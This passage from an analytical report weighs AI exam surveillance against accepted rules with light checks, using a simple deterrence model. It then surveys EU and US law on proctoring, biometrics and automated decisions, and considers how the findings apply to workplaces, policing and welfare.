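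The other version relies on accepted rules and light checks. The teacher discusses the rules with the class and explains the reason for each one. After the exam, the program picks ten students at random and suggests questions about their answers. The teacher talks to each student and decides whether they did their own work. If the teacher always catches the cheats among the ten and never condemns an honest student, copying carries an expected penalty of 3, and a student needs an M of 7 to be honest.

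| | Honest in the exam | Honest on homework |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 50 | 50 |
| Watching that catches half the cheats | 100 | 30 |
| Watching that catches a fifth of the cheats | about 53 | 30 |
| Accepted rules, M unchanged | 65 | 50 |
| Accepted rules, M up by 2 | 75 | 60 |

Strong surveillance works far better in the exam and worse on homework. Weak surveillance is hardly better than none even in the exam, because the loss of M cancels most of the effect of the added penalty. Weak surveillance is a realistic prospect, since the software in Louisville gave most apparent cheats a low priority.

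The two versions also affect respect for rules differently. Cameras may crowd out a student's own respect for rules, while hearing the reasons for a rule may lead a student to take it more seriously. But the safer guess is that hearing the reasons leaves that respect unchanged, since signing a pledge didn't keep the class at Brown honest and signing an honesty statement made no visible difference at the Chinese university.

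Social expectations could favor either version, because cameras can make students more or less confident that their classmates are honest. Under the accepted rules, 25 to 35 students still cheat on the exam, and others will notice. If students respond to each other as people did in the traffic-light experiments, some of the 65 honest students could start cheating the next year. Stanford and Princeton brought back proctors after something similar seemed to happen.

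Watching is the better choice when cheating harms other people. In an entrance exam with 30 places, each successful cheat takes a place from an honest applicant, and a nurse who cheated on a licensing exam may give a patient the wrong dose. Such exams also have no homework that a loss of M could harm. The case for watching is stronger where cheating is already routine, as it was in Romania. The watcher can be a proctor in the room, which worked better than a proctor on a screen in the experiment with children.

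Even then, the program should not impose the penalty. If monitoring works so well that all 100 students are honest, the program will still wrongly penalize about five of them.

For weekly homework and small quizzes, rules that students accept, backed by light checks, are the better choice. A course can combine close monitoring of the final exam with light checks on everything else. The table assumes that students' resentment of exam cameras spreads to homework. If it doesn't, the case for monitoring exams is stronger than the table suggests.

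### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in education and at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover a proctoring program that claimed to detect guilt from a student's nervous face. The Act also classes AI that monitors students for prohibited behavior during tests as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that some systems have a grace period, so some current proctoring programs may avoid the duties for longer.

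The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify AI that monitors exams as high-risk, whether the exam is online or in a hall. They exclude programs that check submitted homework or essays for plagiarism. They also exclude systems that look for bullying in hallways and cafeterias, unless those systems identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. If the final guidelines keep these distinctions, the high-risk category will cover exams, where the case for monitoring is strongest, and leave out much of the software that has caused trouble elsewhere. Schools can't be sure of this yet, because the Commission's separate guidelines for educators say that some behavioral monitoring may be high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

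The draft also exempts a program that a human proctor uses to confirm or deny a suspicion. This is risky, because a proctor who suspects a student and then reads a report of behavior "consistent with cheating" has little reason to reconsider. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the Act, which always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection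 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A European school that let software suspend students without human review could face a case under the same rule.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for the roughly 43 million people who work through apps. Platforms must tell them how automated systems judge their work, and must consult their representatives before changing those systems. Workers can contest decisions, and only a person may decide to suspend or fire them. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write this into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline, and Haász (2026) listed the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók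 védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of the month. The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers, but the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

The United States has no federal law on facial recognition. In September 2023, New York's Education Department banned schools from buying or using it. Districts may use other biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, after examining privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' opinions, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition shut out of New York State schools*. A bill introduced in March 2026 would write the ban into law and extend it to biometric surveillance in private schools as well, according to NYCLU's *Biometrics in Schools Ban*.

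Colorado has been more lenient. Since 2025 it has let schools keep their existing facial recognition systems but required consent for new ones, according to the trade publication ID Tech. These rules cover faces and other biometric data, so they don't apply to programs like Gaggle that read students' messages.

### Workplaces, policing and welfare

When the European Commission considers adding a system to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must weigh whether the people affected can realistically opt out, how much less power they have than whoever uses the system (including because of their age), and whether a bad outcome is easy to reverse. The same questions help test how far findings from schools apply elsewhere.

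Workplaces are in one respect closer to the experimental evidence than schools are, because most of the experiments on following rules and on algorithmic watchers recruited adults who were paid for online tasks or asked to imagine a job. Employees can also quit, so an employer may lose staff over a system they resent, while a school would keep its students. A driver who depends on a single app is more like a student. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings, so complying with the system put them at risk.

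Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, asked 506 employees to judge imagined cases in which an algorithmic manager broke a promise. The employees thought the outcome less fair when the promise was transactional (part of a concrete exchange) than when it concerned the working relationship, especially if the manager had few humanlike traits. The researchers note that such traits can soften people's reactions but may also blur who is accountable. For employers, this suggests that paying people correctly matters more than making the software friendly.

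Evidence from schools is less useful for deciding how to deploy AI in policing. People can't opt out of policing, and a wrongly detained suspect can't get the lost time back. Much of the research on procedural justice comes from policing, but it concerns human officers. Serious crime is also rarer than copied homework, so if a program detected both with the same accuracy, a larger share of the people it accused of serious crime would be innocent. Obeying a machine backed by armed officers is also very weak evidence that someone accepts its authority. The case for a hearing before any lasting penalty is therefore stronger than in schools, and it doesn't depend on whether hearings make people more law-abiding.

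Deterrence is less useful in welfare, because many errors on benefits forms are honest mistakes that no penalty can prevent. Claimants can rarely go elsewhere, and a lost payment can mean unpaid rent. Henning and Langenbach found that individual explanations make automated decisions seem fairer. They studied letters about daycare and refugee housing, which are closer to welfare than to discipline, so the finding probably applies well here. Compliance is a poor measure of success in welfare. If someone repaid a Robodebt demand for money they did not owe, an office that counted repayments would have recorded the mistake as a success.
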